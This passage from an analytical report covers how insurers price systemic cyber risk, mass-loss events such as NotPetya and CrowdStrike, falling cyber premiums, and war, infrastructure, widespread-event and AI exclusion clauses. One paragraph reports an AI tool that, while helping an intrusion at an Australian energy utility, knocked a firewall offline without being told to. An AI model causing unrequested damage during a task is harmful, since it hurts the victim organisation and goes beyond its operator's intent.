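Only the last family is systemic, meaning that one failure could hit every user of a model at once. CyberCube then drew up a grid of the six families against eleven types of insurance policy, from cyber to property and car insurance, and left it blank for insurers to fill in. An insurer that does so may find that one failure at an AI provider would bring claims under several kinds of policy. Even if its cyber and professional liability teams each hold enough capital for their own share, the company can still be short if nobody adds up the two.

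Insurers have a harder time adding up their exposure to AI outages than to outages of ordinary software. According to Hinton, CyberCube says a scan from outside can establish that a company uses Claude but not what it uses Claude for. A firm that drafts emails with it loses little in an outage, while a firm that runs its order system on it may have to stop work. CyberCube thinks insurers will have to monitor AI use from inside their customers' systems, with consent, because answers to a yearly questionnaire go out of date too quickly.

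For now, cloud infrastructure may be a bigger shared dependency than AI suppliers. In June 2026 CyberCube called it the more immediate systemic threat (Intelligent Insurer, *Cloud risk still outweighs AI as a systemic cyber threat, says CyberCube*, 2026).

Cryptography is shared more widely than any cloud provider. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding the methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

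This is a good example of a dependency that insurers can't diversify away, although no insurer has lost money because of it and the warning came before any known attack. A customer can move to another cloud provider, but it can't easily avoid encryption that its bank, its software suppliers and its own customers all use. Replacement encryption already exists, so the danger depends largely on how quickly organisations adopt it, and those that install ordinary updates late will probably adopt it late too.

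### What past attacks reveal about the worst one

Nagaraj and Lee argue that insurers will misjudge the worst case if they rely on history, because most past attackers were criminals who wanted money and had good reasons to avoid targets whose failure would cause widespread harm.

Attacking a shared system costs more than attacking a single company and brings a greater risk of punishment, but the harm grows with the number of firms that use the system. An attacker therefore prefers the shared system only when enough firms use it. Suppose attacking a shared supplier costs $2 million more than attacking one company, and a criminal regards the added risk of prison as equivalent to another $8 million. He could make $500,000 from the single company, or $1,000 from each of the supplier's customers. He would do better attacking the supplier only if it had more than 10,500 customers, because he would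 have to make up the extra $10 million and the $500,000 he could have made from the single company.

If a saboteur values the same damage 20 times as much as a criminal does and isn't afraid of prison, the supplier becomes the better target for him at 600 customers. Suppliers with 600 to 10,500 customers would then have a clean record as long as only criminals were interested in them.

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that sabotage, even if rare, can completely determine an insurer's losses in its worst years. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a sabotage attack that costs the insurer $600 million, and criminals never cost it more than $80 million in a year. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is then $600 million, whatever the criminals do. Better data on criminals improves the estimate for the other 99% of years but not for the worst 1%.

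The proof is sound, but it assumes that saboteurs exist who would do much more damage than any criminal, and that they strike with a known probability. Insurers most need to settle whether those assumptions hold. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and don't model insurance prices. If the chance of sabotage is one in 10,000 a year, few insurers would hold capital against it.

The argument also relies on the historical record being more one-sided than it is. The record includes NotPetya, a destructive attack that the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, but also repeated attacks on shared software by CL0P, which wanted only money. Criminals' behaviour therefore gives insurers some information about mass events. By Nagaraj and Lee's own condition, AI should add to that information. If AI cuts the extra cost of attacking the supplier from $2 million to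 $200,000, the criminal's threshold falls from 10,500 customers to 8,700. The fall is small because most of the threshold comes from his fear of prison.

The argument is strongest against insurers that price rare events from their own claims. Catastrophe models already start from imagined events, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend for stress tests. For these models, Nagaraj and Lee's point about missing history applies to the probabilities that modellers assign to those events.

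### What mass events have cost insurers

Three events have hit large numbers of firms at once. In June 2017 NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and destroyed their data. In 2023 CL0P carried out its MOVEit campaign. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

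| Event | Estimated total loss | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | about $10 billion | about $3 billion, mostly under property and other non-cyber policies |
| MOVEit, 2023 | no agreed figure | perhaps up to $950 million |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion at Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft | $540 million to $1.5 billion |

The NotPetya total is a White House estimate, and the insured figure comes from Property Claim Services, an insurance data company. For CrowdStrike, the insurance company Parametrix estimated the Fortune 500's loss and thought insurance would cover 10–20% of it, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Cyber Insurance News, the trade publication Hinton writes for, reported an estimate from CyberCube of up to $1.5 billion. These figures come from different methods and cover different sets of companies.

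MOVEit losses are harder to estimate, because much of the cost came from lawyers, notices to customers and lawsuits that take years to settle. The table's figure is a rough calculation that assumes 2,500 organisations were affected, half had cyber insurance and each insured organisation claimed $759,000, the average for Chubb's middle-market customers. Insurers would then owe about $950 million, though a few very large lawsuits could raise the total.

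Insurers bore roughly a third of the loss from NotPetya and perhaps a fifth or less from CrowdStrike, partly because many victims had no cyber cover. Other victims had losses below their retention, or restored their systems within the waiting period, the hours an interruption must last before many policies pay for lost income.

So a small insured loss partly reflects how few victims had coverage. If insurers had covered 60% of the $5.4 billion, they would have owed $3.2 billion, about a fifth of the worldwide cyber premiums Swiss Re projects for 2026. Policymakers who, like Pain and Romanosky, want many more firms to buy cyber insurance are also asking insurers to accept larger losses from the next such event.

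### Why simultaneous claims may stay rare

In the early 2000s, reinsurers stopped covering cyber risk because they expected what some called a "cyber hurricane", according to Böhme and colleagues. More than twenty years later, losses on cyber policies from any single event have been modest. Even the high estimate for the CrowdStrike outage is about 9% of current annual worldwide cyber premiums.

Steady results also imply low correlation. If the 10,000-policy insurer's claims costs usually stay within about 20% of the average, the formula puts ρ at roughly 0.0007, far below the 0.01 that caused trouble above. Anyone who thinks claims are strongly correlated has to explain why insurers' results don't vary more from year to year.

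A decade without a mass event is good evidence against frequent ones but weak evidence against rare ones. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that mass events never happen and that they happen once every ten years on average. After ten years without one, she should put the chance of the second possibility at about 26%. If the second possibility were one event every 50 years, the same ten years should only lower her estimate from 50% to 45%.

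Cyber losses at individual firms seem less extreme than losses from other operational failures. Böhme and colleagues cite a study of 994 cyber incidents by Biener, Eling and Wirfs, in which the average loss was $40.5 million but half of the incidents cost $1.9 million or less. Very large losses were less common in these incidents than in operational losses unrelated to computers. This helps an insurer worried about one enormous claim, but it doesn't show how many firms might claim at once.

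A better reason to expect few simultaneous claims is that criminals would struggle to handle so many victims at once. If each victim takes 40 hours of work after the break-in, the figure used earlier, 3,000 victims take 120,000 hours, and a gang would need about 700 people to do that work in a month. Check Point counted only 2,830 victims of all gangs worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, a record, and the 3,000 in the example are customers of one insurer. Criminals who can't collect from most of their victims, as CL0P couldn't after MOVEit, have little reason to disrupt thousands of firms in the same week.

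But an insurer owes money when a customer suffers a loss, whether or not anyone collects a ransom. In the example of the manufacturer, the ransom was a tenth of the $2.5 million total. A gang can steal data from 3,000 firms and negotiate with 50 of them, and the others still have to investigate, notify their customers and deal with lawsuits. Many of their claims would be small and some would fall below the retention, so the limit on collecting ransoms still helps insurers. It helps most with attacks that stop a business, which take the most work and cause the largest claims.

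Automated tools could loosen even that limit by causing unintended damage. In June 2026 an AI helping with an intrusion at an Australian energy utility knocked a firewall offline, according to Hinton's account of an investigation by Gambit Security. The person running it wanted access, and nobody had told the AI to cause an outage. If software like that ran against thousands of companies, the number of outages wouldn't depend on how many victims the criminals could handle, just as it doesn't with sabotage or faulty updates.

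Insurers can also reduce correlation by choosing which customers to cover. Suppose the insurer arranges its pool so that no supplier serves more than 10% of it. It then faces three separate events that each hit 10% of the pool once in 50 years, instead of one that hits 30%. The expected cost is still $12 million a year. But the chance of two events in the same year is only about one in 800, so the insurer might hold capital for just one, or $200 million. That capital would cost $16 million a year instead of $48 million, and the total charge for mass events would fall from $60 million to $28 million.

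CyberCube's *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* makes a broader case for diversifying in this way. Diversifying works for suppliers that have competitors. It works less well for operating systems and the largest cloud providers, where the alternatives may not have enough customers to fill a pool, and it hardly works at all for encryption.

Insurers that diversify also rely on a model of which companies depend on which others. CyberCube says 75% of the top 40 US and European cyber insurers use its analytics. If its model underestimated a dependency, many of them could be short of capital for the same event, and so could the reinsurers they were counting on to pay.

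## What premiums and claims show about AI risk

Insurers that expected AI to cause far more or far larger losses would want to charge more. Yet cyber insurance got cheaper for more than three years, while AI models went from being of little use in hacking to breaking into test networks unaided. Either insurers have good reason to think the added risk is modest, or competition has pushed prices below what insurers will eventually need to pay claims.

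### How prices rose and fell

Cyber insurance prices rose sharply after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. In the last quarter of 2021, clients of Marsh, a large insurance broker, faced prices 130% higher than a year earlier in the United States, 92% higher in Britain and 65% higher in continental Europe, according to its *Global insurance markets*. The US increase had been 96% in the previous quarter (Carrier Management, 2022). Insurers also raised retentions and narrowed cover, so customers got less for their money.

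A survey by the Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers, a US trade body, found that cyber premiums rose 27.6% in the third quarter of 2021, according to Insurance Insider US's *Commercial P&C rate increases accelerate to 8.9% in Q3*. That was a record for the survey, but much smaller than the 96% rise in Marsh's index for the same quarter. Marsh's index leans towards large companies, which probably explains part of the gap.

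Much of the rise in prices came from a shortage of insurers willing to sell. One insurer told S&P Global in 2022 that prices depended less on demand than on how much cover insurers would offer and what they had to charge to withstand their losses.

By Marsh's measure, cyber insurance rates worldwide began falling in the third quarter of 2023 and have fallen every quarter since. In the last quarter of 2025, they were down 7%, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026). US rates were down 3%, their 11th fall in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *Q4 Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4%, in 6th Quarterly Decline* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, the worldwide fall had slowed to 4%, the 13th in a row, and US rates were flat, according to Hemenway's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (2026).

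S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, also found that US rates had levelled off after 13 quarters of decline, while European prices remained under pressure. It thinks US rates could rise in the second half of 2027 (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*). A Marsh broker told S&P Global that British rates in mid-2026 were down 7% on average, 12% for mid-market customers and 19% for companies with £1 billion to £5 billion in revenue.

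Prices have dropped less than 13 falls in a row might suggest. Each fall is measured over a year, and those years overlap, so the 13 can't be multiplied together. If a company's premium rose 130%, from $100,000 to $230,000, and then fell 7% a year for three years, the company would still pay about $185,000. The same Marsh broker said prices were still above their level before 2019.

The rate also doesn't reflect changes in what the policy covers. Insurers have been widening cover to attract customers, so a flat rate can hide a price cut. After an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month in 2025, insurers created policies for small suppliers that lose sales when a big customer shuts down. S&P Global points out that this kind of cover links policyholders' losses, so insurers are taking on more risk of many claims at once, at lower prices.

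### What claims cost, by size of firm

Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) splits its US customers by revenue. The last two columns multiply frequency by severity.

| Customer's yearly revenue | Claims per 100 policies, 2024 | Claims per 100 policies, 2025 | Claims cost per policy, 2024 | Claims cost per policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 1.21 | 1.39 | $2,600 | $2,000 |
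| $100 million to $1 billion | 6.02 | 5.22 | $37,300 | $39,600 |
| Over $1 billion | 15.16 | 9.95 | $336,000 | $441,000 |

Chubb's smallest customers claimed 15% more often, as one would expect if cheaper attacks were reaching them. But their average claim fell by a third, to about $142,000, so Chubb paid roughly a quarter less in claims per policy. Large companies claimed a third less often, but their average claim doubled to $4.4 million.

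Chubb blames the larger claims on lost income and on lawsuits over data and privacy. Some of those lawsuits involve no attacker. In one case, law firms sent thousands of demands to a company over tracking code on its website, and the claims settled for about $6.5 million. So the rise in claim costs among large US firms is poor evidence about AI risk.

Chubb's European and British figures are less affected by lawsuits. Among firms there with revenue under $10 million, claims nearly doubled in 2025, from 0.85 to 1.58 per 100 policies, while medium-sized and large firms claimed less often. This fits what we would expect if the cheap-attack argument were right. But the figures cover only one year at one insurer, and the rise only returned the small firms' rate to about its 2020 level. If that rate keeps climbing in 2026, the pattern will be much harder to dismiss.

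Coalition, another cyber insurer, found a similar gap between large and small customers. In 2025 its customers with over $100 million in revenue made 5.72 claims per 100 policies, and those with under $25 million made 1.21, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. The average loss fell 7% to $268,000 for the larger group and 15% to $77,000 for the smaller.

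Claims at Coalition for fraud that tricks staff into sending money became 18% less frequent in 2025, and the average loss fell 14%. These claims should have shown AI's effect early. An underwriter at the insurer Markel told S&P Global that AI had so far influenced claims mostly through more convincing emails and faked voices or video, which criminals use in this kind of fraud. Criminals may well be writing better messages despite the decline in Coalition's claims.

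National totals are a rougher measure. US cyber claims rose almost 40% in 2024, to nearly 50,000, while the number of policies hardly changed and premiums fell 7%, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. The American Academy of Actuaries puts the average loss ratio for 2022 to 2024 between 40% and 50%. Claims costs therefore can't have risen nearly as fast as the number of claims, and most of the additional claims were probably small.

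The US loss ratio rose 4.3 points to 53% in 2025, its second yearly increase, according to *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*. US rates fell about 5% in late 2024 and 3% in late 2025, and price cuts of that size alone would have raised the ratio from 48.7% to between 50.2% and 51.3%. The rest of the rise implies that insurers paid 3–6% more in claims for the same cover than the year before.

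Even that estimate may reflect more than changes in danger, since broader policies produce more claims at the same level of danger. Fred Eslami of AM Best, the rating agency behind the 53% figure, also notes that large companies with good security have been moving their cyber cover to captives, which are insurers that companies set up to insure themselves. The regulators' data leave out captives, so if the safest customers move to them, the reported loss ratio goes up even if nobody has become riskier.

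### Four explanations for falling prices

Four explanations could account for prices falling while attackers were adopting AI. They can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Surplus capital and competition | Prices fall in unrelated kinds of insurance too, and fall most for the customers insurers compete for hardest |
| Better security | Firms of a given size claim less often |
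| Victims refusing to pay | Ransomware claims get cheaper, even if they don't get rarer |
| Underpricing | Loss ratios keep rising, and old claims cost more than insurers assumed |

Competition among insurers fits the record best. In the third quarter of 2026, property insurance rates fell 10% worldwide, more than twice as much as cyber rates, during a mild US hurricane season that was unrelated to hacking. In the Council's survey a year earlier, 43% of respondents had seen insurers offer more cyber cover, and about a quarter called the increase significant, according to Insurance Journal. In Britain, companies with over £1 billion in revenue got the biggest discounts, and insurers also competed hard for first-time buyers.

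But insurers with plenty of capital still raised prices where they saw claims costs rising. US casualty insurance, which covers injuries and lawsuits, got 9% more expensive in the last quarter of 2025 because courts were awarding larger sums. Insurers cut cyber prices in the same quarter, which suggests that most of them saw no comparable rise in cyber claims costs.

The evidence that better security lowered premiums comes mainly from the years before AI attacks became common. Between 2020 and 2022, claims per policy fell by more than half among Chubb's medium-sized and large US customers, which Chubb credits to better defences. Some of that fall may have come from the higher retentions of 2021, which kept small losses off insurers' books, and from insurers dropping risky customers. Since 2022, claims per policy have drifted down slightly for Chubb's medium-sized US customers and up for its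 small and large ones. Better security can therefore explain why prices came off their peak, but not why they were still falling in 2025.

Refusing to pay ransoms reduces insurers' losses only modestly. A record 86% of Coalition's policyholders hit by ransomware in 2025 refused to pay, even though initial demands rose 47% to more than $1 million. But in the earlier example of a manufacturer, the ransom was only $250,000 of a $2.5 million loss. If the share of such victims who pay fell from 30% to 14%, the average loss would drop by $40,000, or less than 2%. Data theft costs money whether or not the victim pays to keep the data private. Coalition's ransomware claims involving both data theft and encryption averaged $302,000, twice the average for encryption alone. Refusals would reduce losses more if they eventually drove criminals out of the business.

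Ordinary claims aren't underpriced yet, because at a 53% loss ratio, an insurer that spends 30% of premiums on expenses still keeps 17% for its investors. But the 2025 ratio could get worse, because third-party claims are slow to settle and, according to Insurance Journal, are rising by about 30%. AM Best expects the burden to fall on surplus lines insurers, which sell specialised policies under lighter regulation. They already had a loss ratio of nearly 56%, against about 50% for other insurers, and they write almost two-thirds of US cyber premiums.

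New entrants are another concern. *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* reports that Fitch, another rating agency, warns of "naive capacity", meaning insurers that expand quickly without enough experience of claims. Fitch found that the number of US cyber policies rose about 34% in 2025. It put premium growth at nearly 11%, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026). Premium per policy therefore fell about 17%, far more than rates did, presumably because many of the new policies were small. AM Best doubts that the market grew much, because it attributes most of the increase in premiums to one insurer, Beazley, moving business from an offshore company to a US one.

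For ordinary claims, the evidence suggests that competition was the main cause of the price cuts and that the security improvements of 2020–22 made them affordable. It doesn't show whether insurers charge enough to cover a rare event that hits many policyholders at once.

### A tenfold rise in risk?

In October 2026 Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said that AI had increased cyber risk tenfold. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) contrasted his warnings about models like Claude Mythos with still-falling cyber insurance prices. Two weeks later Marsh reported that cyber insurance prices had fallen 4% worldwide in the third quarter and had not changed in the United States.

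Whether these conflict depends on what Dimon meant by "risk." If he meant the chance that an ordinary company suffers a loss, Chubb's medium-sized US customers would be making about 52 claims per 100 policies instead of 5, and a loss ratio of 53% would become 530%. The claims figures show nothing like that. But the figures by firm size end in December 2025, at least seven months before criminals began using ARTEX, and an insurer selling a policy in September 2026 had few claims from automated attacks to go on.

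He could also have meant that attackers make ten times as many attempts. That could be true with no change in claims if defenders block nearly all of the extra attempts. Or he could have meant the danger of a very large attack, which neither the claims record nor insurance rates would test well. A tenfold increase would turn a one-in-50-year event into a one-in-five-year event, but there would still be about an even chance of going three years without one.

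Rates are a weak rebuttal to Dimon because they depend on how many insurers want the business as well as on the danger. Even an insurer that believed him couldn't raise its prices far without losing customers to its rivals. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports a more measured view from the rating agency Moody's, which found that AI had so far strengthened existing kinds of attack without creating new ones, although it had cut the time some attacks take from weeks to hours. The claims data for 2025 roughly match that finding, but it isn't enough for insurers to work out how much to charge for 2027.

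### How little a quiet period proves

Cyber insurance prices have been falling for about three years, and insurers have made money throughout. For different true probabilities of a mass event, the table shows the chance of three years without one and how long such a run would have to last before we could reject that probability at 95% confidence.

| True chance of a mass event each year | Chance that three years pass without one | Quiet years needed to reject it |
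|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 94% | 149 |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 29 |
| 1 in 5 | 51% | 14 |

Suppose an insurer sets its premiums for an event expected once in 50 years, but the real chance is one in ten each year. It would still have a nearly three-quarters chance of going three years without the event, and would probably report good profits. Waiting for more data doesn't help much either. Cyber insurance is only about 30 years old, and attackers' abilities in the 2000s are a poor guide to their abilities now.

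An insurer can make good profits in a quiet year and still be charging too little to cover a rare, large event. The insurer in the previous section needs $100 million a year before expenses, made up of $40 million for ordinary claims and $60 million for a one-in-50-year event. Only $12 million of that $60 million is the event's average annual cost, and the rest pays for capital. With expenses at 30% of premiums, the insurer has to charge about $143 million, so its loss ratio in a quiet year should be only 28%. If it charged nothing for the event, it would collect about $57 million and its quiet-year loss ratio would be 70%.

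At the actual 2025 ratio of 53%, this insurer would collect about $75 million. After expenses and ordinary claims it would have $13 million left, enough to cover the average cost of the event but almost nothing to pay for the capital. Spreading its customers among different suppliers, as in the previous section, cuts the charge for mass events to $28 million a year and raises the right quiet-year loss ratio to 41%, still well below 53%. These pools are invented, and a smaller or rarer event would justify a ratio of 53%. But an insurer can look profitable for decades while charging too little, and the right loss ratio depends on the probability of a mass event, which nobody can measure well.

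### Signs that would point to underpricing

Insurers passed about 44% of cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2024, according to Jain (2025) in *Pressures for cyber re/insurers in mature markets*, so reinsurance prices are another place to look for signs of AI risk. They currently show little sign of alarm, but they are affected by the same surplus of capital as insurance prices. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026) forecasts that reinsurance in general will get cheaper in 2027 because capital is plentiful. Cheap cyber reinsurance may therefore add no information beyond what cheap cyber insurance already provides.

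A more informative sign would be reinsurers charging more to cover a single large cyber event while property reinsurance kept getting cheaper. A shortage of capital couldn't explain that, so the reason would probably be fear of correlated losses. So far the evidence points the other way, as the price of Beazley's catastrophe bonds has fallen from nearly 11 times the expected loss to about seven. Another warning would be reinsurers cutting back on cover for single events while covering ordinary claims as cheaply as before.

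For ordinary claims, one sign to watch is whether insurers revise their loss ratios for past years upwards. Suppose third-party claims make up 40% of the 2025 total and eventually cost 30% more than insurers assumed. The 2025 loss ratio would rise from 53% to about 59%, long after insurers had set their prices for 2026 and 2027. Upward revisions for several years in a row would mean that insurers had been cutting prices based on overestimated profits.

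The levelling-off of US rates also makes the next loss ratios easier to interpret. Falling prices pushed the ratio up in 2025, but most of the policies that produce claims in 2027 will have sold at roughly flat prices. If the loss ratio still climbs by several points, claims must be getting more frequent or more expensive, or the wider cover must be costing insurers more than they expected. S&P expects insurers to respond with gradual price rises and thinks a late, sharp correction like the one in 2021 is less likely. AM Best also said that a significant jump in claims could bring price corrections, according to *AM Best Maintains Stable Outlook for Global Cyber Insurance Market*. In July 2026 it didn't expect prices to stabilise soon, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026), but US rates had stopped falling by the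 end of September.

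## What exclusion clauses leave uninsured

Cyber insurance prices depend on competition as well as risk, so they reveal little about how worried insurers are about AI. Policy wording is more direct evidence, because an insurer that excludes a loss has decided not to cover it at the premium it charges. Most of the cyber clauses below limit coverage for losses that could hit many policyholders at once, and none depends on whether the attacker used AI.

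In general, a policyholder must show that a loss falls within the cover, and the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. The wordings here are specimens and models, so they don't show how common they are in actual policies.

### War and state-backed attacks

NotPetya led to two well-known lawsuits over old war exclusions in property policies. The drug company Merck claimed for damage to its computers, and eight insurers disputed $699 million of the claim because the policies excluded "hostile/warlike action". The food company Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, over a claim of about $100 million and settled in 2022.

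Merck won in a New Jersey appeals court (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*). The court thought that calling an attack "hostile" stretched the word too far when the target was a company supplying accounting software to civilian customers, outside any armed conflict. The law firm Kennedys argues in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* that the court was wrong because it relied on an idea of "traditional" warfare that isn't in the policy, and on cases decided before the internet existed. Kennedys also points out that doubt about who carried out the attack wasn't the reason the insurers lost. Merck settled in early 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

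In August 2022 Lloyd's, the London market where groups of insurers called syndicates sell cover, required its members to address state-backed attacks explicitly in their cyber policies. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sorts the resulting clauses into types, and the table covers the four main ones.

| Clause type | State attack that is part of a war | State attack outside war that cripples a country | Lloyd's position |
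|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded, like every other state attack | Allowed |
| 2 | Excluded | Excluded everywhere | Allowed |
| 3 | Excluded | Excluded only for systems in that country | Allowed |
| 4 | Excluded only in the countries at war | Excluded only for systems in that country | Barred since January 2025 |

Since July 2024 Lloyd's has also required insurance policies to include a compliant clause. An insurer that wants to cover cyberattacks in a conventional war has to sell that cover separately and word it clearly.

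*War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2*, a model clause from the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, dated November 2021, requires the insurer to prove that the exclusion applies. The main evidence is whether the government of the country hosting the affected computers blames another state for the attack. Until that government decides, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and meanwhile "no loss shall be paid". If the government takes unreasonably long or never decides, the insurer has to prove its case with other evidence. State attacks too small to trigger the exclusion are covered only up to limits written into the policy. If the insurer leaves the limits blank, those attacks aren't covered.

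A January 2023 version, *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2*, keeps the limits but drops the rules for attributing an attack to a state. It also extends the definition of a state attack to copying data, so a policy whose limits are left blank wouldn't cover state espionage. The association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, from the same month, is less restrictive. It has no special limits for smaller state attacks, and both sides are asked to consider whatever reasonable evidence is available. It excludes attacks that seriously disrupt a country's essential services or damage its security, but the exclusion doesn't apply to their effects on computers outside that country.

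Merck might still have had a dispute under No. 4. Its American computers were outside Ukraine, the country NotPetya hit hardest. But the clause also excludes any state attack carried out as part of a war, wherever the computers are, and Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014. The dispute would have been about whether NotPetya was part of that war, rather than about the meaning of "hostile".

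In *Cyber War Clauses*, the association gives no advice on whether any of these clauses would work in court.

### Infrastructure failure

A cyber policy usually excludes losses from the failure of power or communications networks that the customer doesn't control. A standard US cyber form reproduced by PropertyCasualty360 (2021) excludes failures of an outside power supply and of internet, mobile or satellite services. Beazley (2021) uses similar wording. The insurer only has to show that the failure caused the loss, not whether a storm, a criminal or a foreign army caused the failure, so this exclusion is much easier to prove than a war exclusion.

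Cloud providers are harder to classify. Tokio Marine HCC's specimen British policy, *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (2026), covers income lost when an attack or a mistake stops a cloud provider's systems. But it excludes losses from any regional, national or global failure of "infrastructure", including the internet, even when something else contributed to the loss. If an attack on a cloud provider also disrupted internet traffic across a country, the insurer and the policyholder could each cite a clause that supported them.

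Infrastructure exclusions can remove cover for some of the same losses as war exclusions. Lloyd's accepts a fifth type of clause, which measures severe harm to a country partly by how widely infrastructure fails. The Lloyd's Market Association notes that the version drafted by the broker Marsh doesn't apply when infrastructure the customer controls fails.

The Carnegie Endowment (2020), a Washington think tank, went further and proposed an exclusion for cyber catastrophes based on the size of their impact. Insurers would then no longer need to use "war" as a crude substitute for catastrophe. The think tank warned that the clause could exclude almost anything unless it was limited to extreme events.

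### Caps on widespread events

Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021) describes a way for an insurer to limit its mass losses without excluding them. Ordinary incidents get the policy's normal terms, while widespread ones can have their own limit, retention and coinsurance (the share of each loss that the customer pays). Widespread incidents include attacks through shared software, attacks that exploit serious flaws, and large cloud outages. Chubb lists NotPetya as a past example.

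Chubb's subsidiary Westchester gives an example in *Cyber Systemic Risk/Product Update* (2021) of a policy with a $10 million limit, a 5% sublimit for widespread events and 50% coinsurance. If a widespread event causes a $1 million loss, the insurer pays $500,000, which uses up the sublimit. If the loss is $500,000, it pays $250,000. Westchester estimated that about 90% of past losses would have counted as ordinary incidents. Customers could also buy more cover for widespread events.

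Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026) is harsher and removes nearly all cover for a hack if related hacks hit 150 of the insurer's other policyholders and the victims discover them, or should have discovered them, within 90 days of the first discovery. Hacks are related if they share an attacker, a method, a flaw or an affected supplier. Attacks that trick the victim's staff into taking a further step don't count.

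Under this clause, one more victim can eliminate almost the entire payout. Suppose each claim would cost $200,000. If an attack hits 150 of the company's policyholders, each has only 149 fellow victims, and the company owes $30 million. If it hits 151, the company owes almost nothing, so the clause limits the insurer's accumulated losses by leaving them with its customers. A customer can't know how many others the same insurer covers, and an early victim might wait three months to learn whether its loss is covered.

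### Unpatched software

Some clauses reduce cover for firms that are slow to install updates. When prices were rising, some British and Canadian insurers refused claims if the customer hadn't fixed a flaw with a severity score of 8 out of 10 within 30 days, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025). Tiago Henriques of Coalition objects that criminals exploit only 1–2% of new flaws, so firms would have to rush to fix many that don't matter. Coalition competes with the insurers he criticises, but his point fits the earlier finding that attackers exploited only 5.5% of known flaws over a decade.

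Chubb's 2021 approach is softer. Customers get 45 days to install an update, and after that they bear a share of the loss that rises at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days. Chubb accepts that even a well-run company may need to test an update before installing it.

Both periods are long compared with the speed of attacks. Chubb's *Stay Ahead* (2024), citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that attackers use half of all known exploited flaws within two days of discovery and three-quarters within a month. A 45-day clause therefore does little to protect the insurer during the first wave of attacks. A much shorter period would protect the insurer, but only by leaving firms that update at an ordinary pace uninsured.

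### AI exclusions

The best-known AI exclusions aren't in cyber policies at all. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard forms for US insurers, released three optional ones for general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage suffered by other people. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces them:

| Form | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
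| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as libel |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage in product liability cover |

Each exclusion form applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code. The forms took effect in January 2026. In July, an interviewee in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) didn't know how many insurers were using them. He thought that without exclusions, some underwriters might refuse the business.

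These forms barely affect a ransomware claim, which belongs under a cyber policy. But they aren't limited to AI that the policyholder uses. Suppose criminals' AI agents shut down a warehouse's control system and a falling load injures a visitor. The Tokio Marine HCC cyber policy excludes bodily injury, and a general liability policy with CG 40 47 might exclude this injury too, because it arose out of the criminals' AI. The warehouse could then be uninsured for the injury even if it had both policies.

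The effect of an AI exclusion also depends on whose AI it names. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, by the lawyers Dubose and Van Houten (2026), quotes one that excludes claims involving generative AI use "by the insured". In a cyber policy, that wording would still leave losses from criminals' use of AI covered. The insurer Berkley's exclusion for specialty policies applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", a US association of insurance agents. In a cyber policy, this broader wording would exclude those losses.

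### Silent cover and the RAND study

Most insurers have neither excluded AI nor promised to cover it. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research organisation, studied the market in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026). They read the policy forms that insurers file with US state regulators, and databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuits and state laws. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes the three groups they found.

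Some insurers exclude AI. Berkley's exclusion extends to statements a company makes about its AI, so directors accused of exaggerating its abilities to investors would lose their cover. Other insurers explicitly cover some AI losses. Munich Re insures losses from AI that performs badly, invents facts or discriminates, and in 2024 Coalition added wording that confirms cover for security failures caused by AI and for payment fraud that uses faked voices or video. The largest group of insurers has neither excluded AI nor confirmed cover for it. RAND concluded that when a policy doesn't mention AI, losses may still be covered but disputes are more likely, because the outcome depends on wording written before anyone had such losses in mind.

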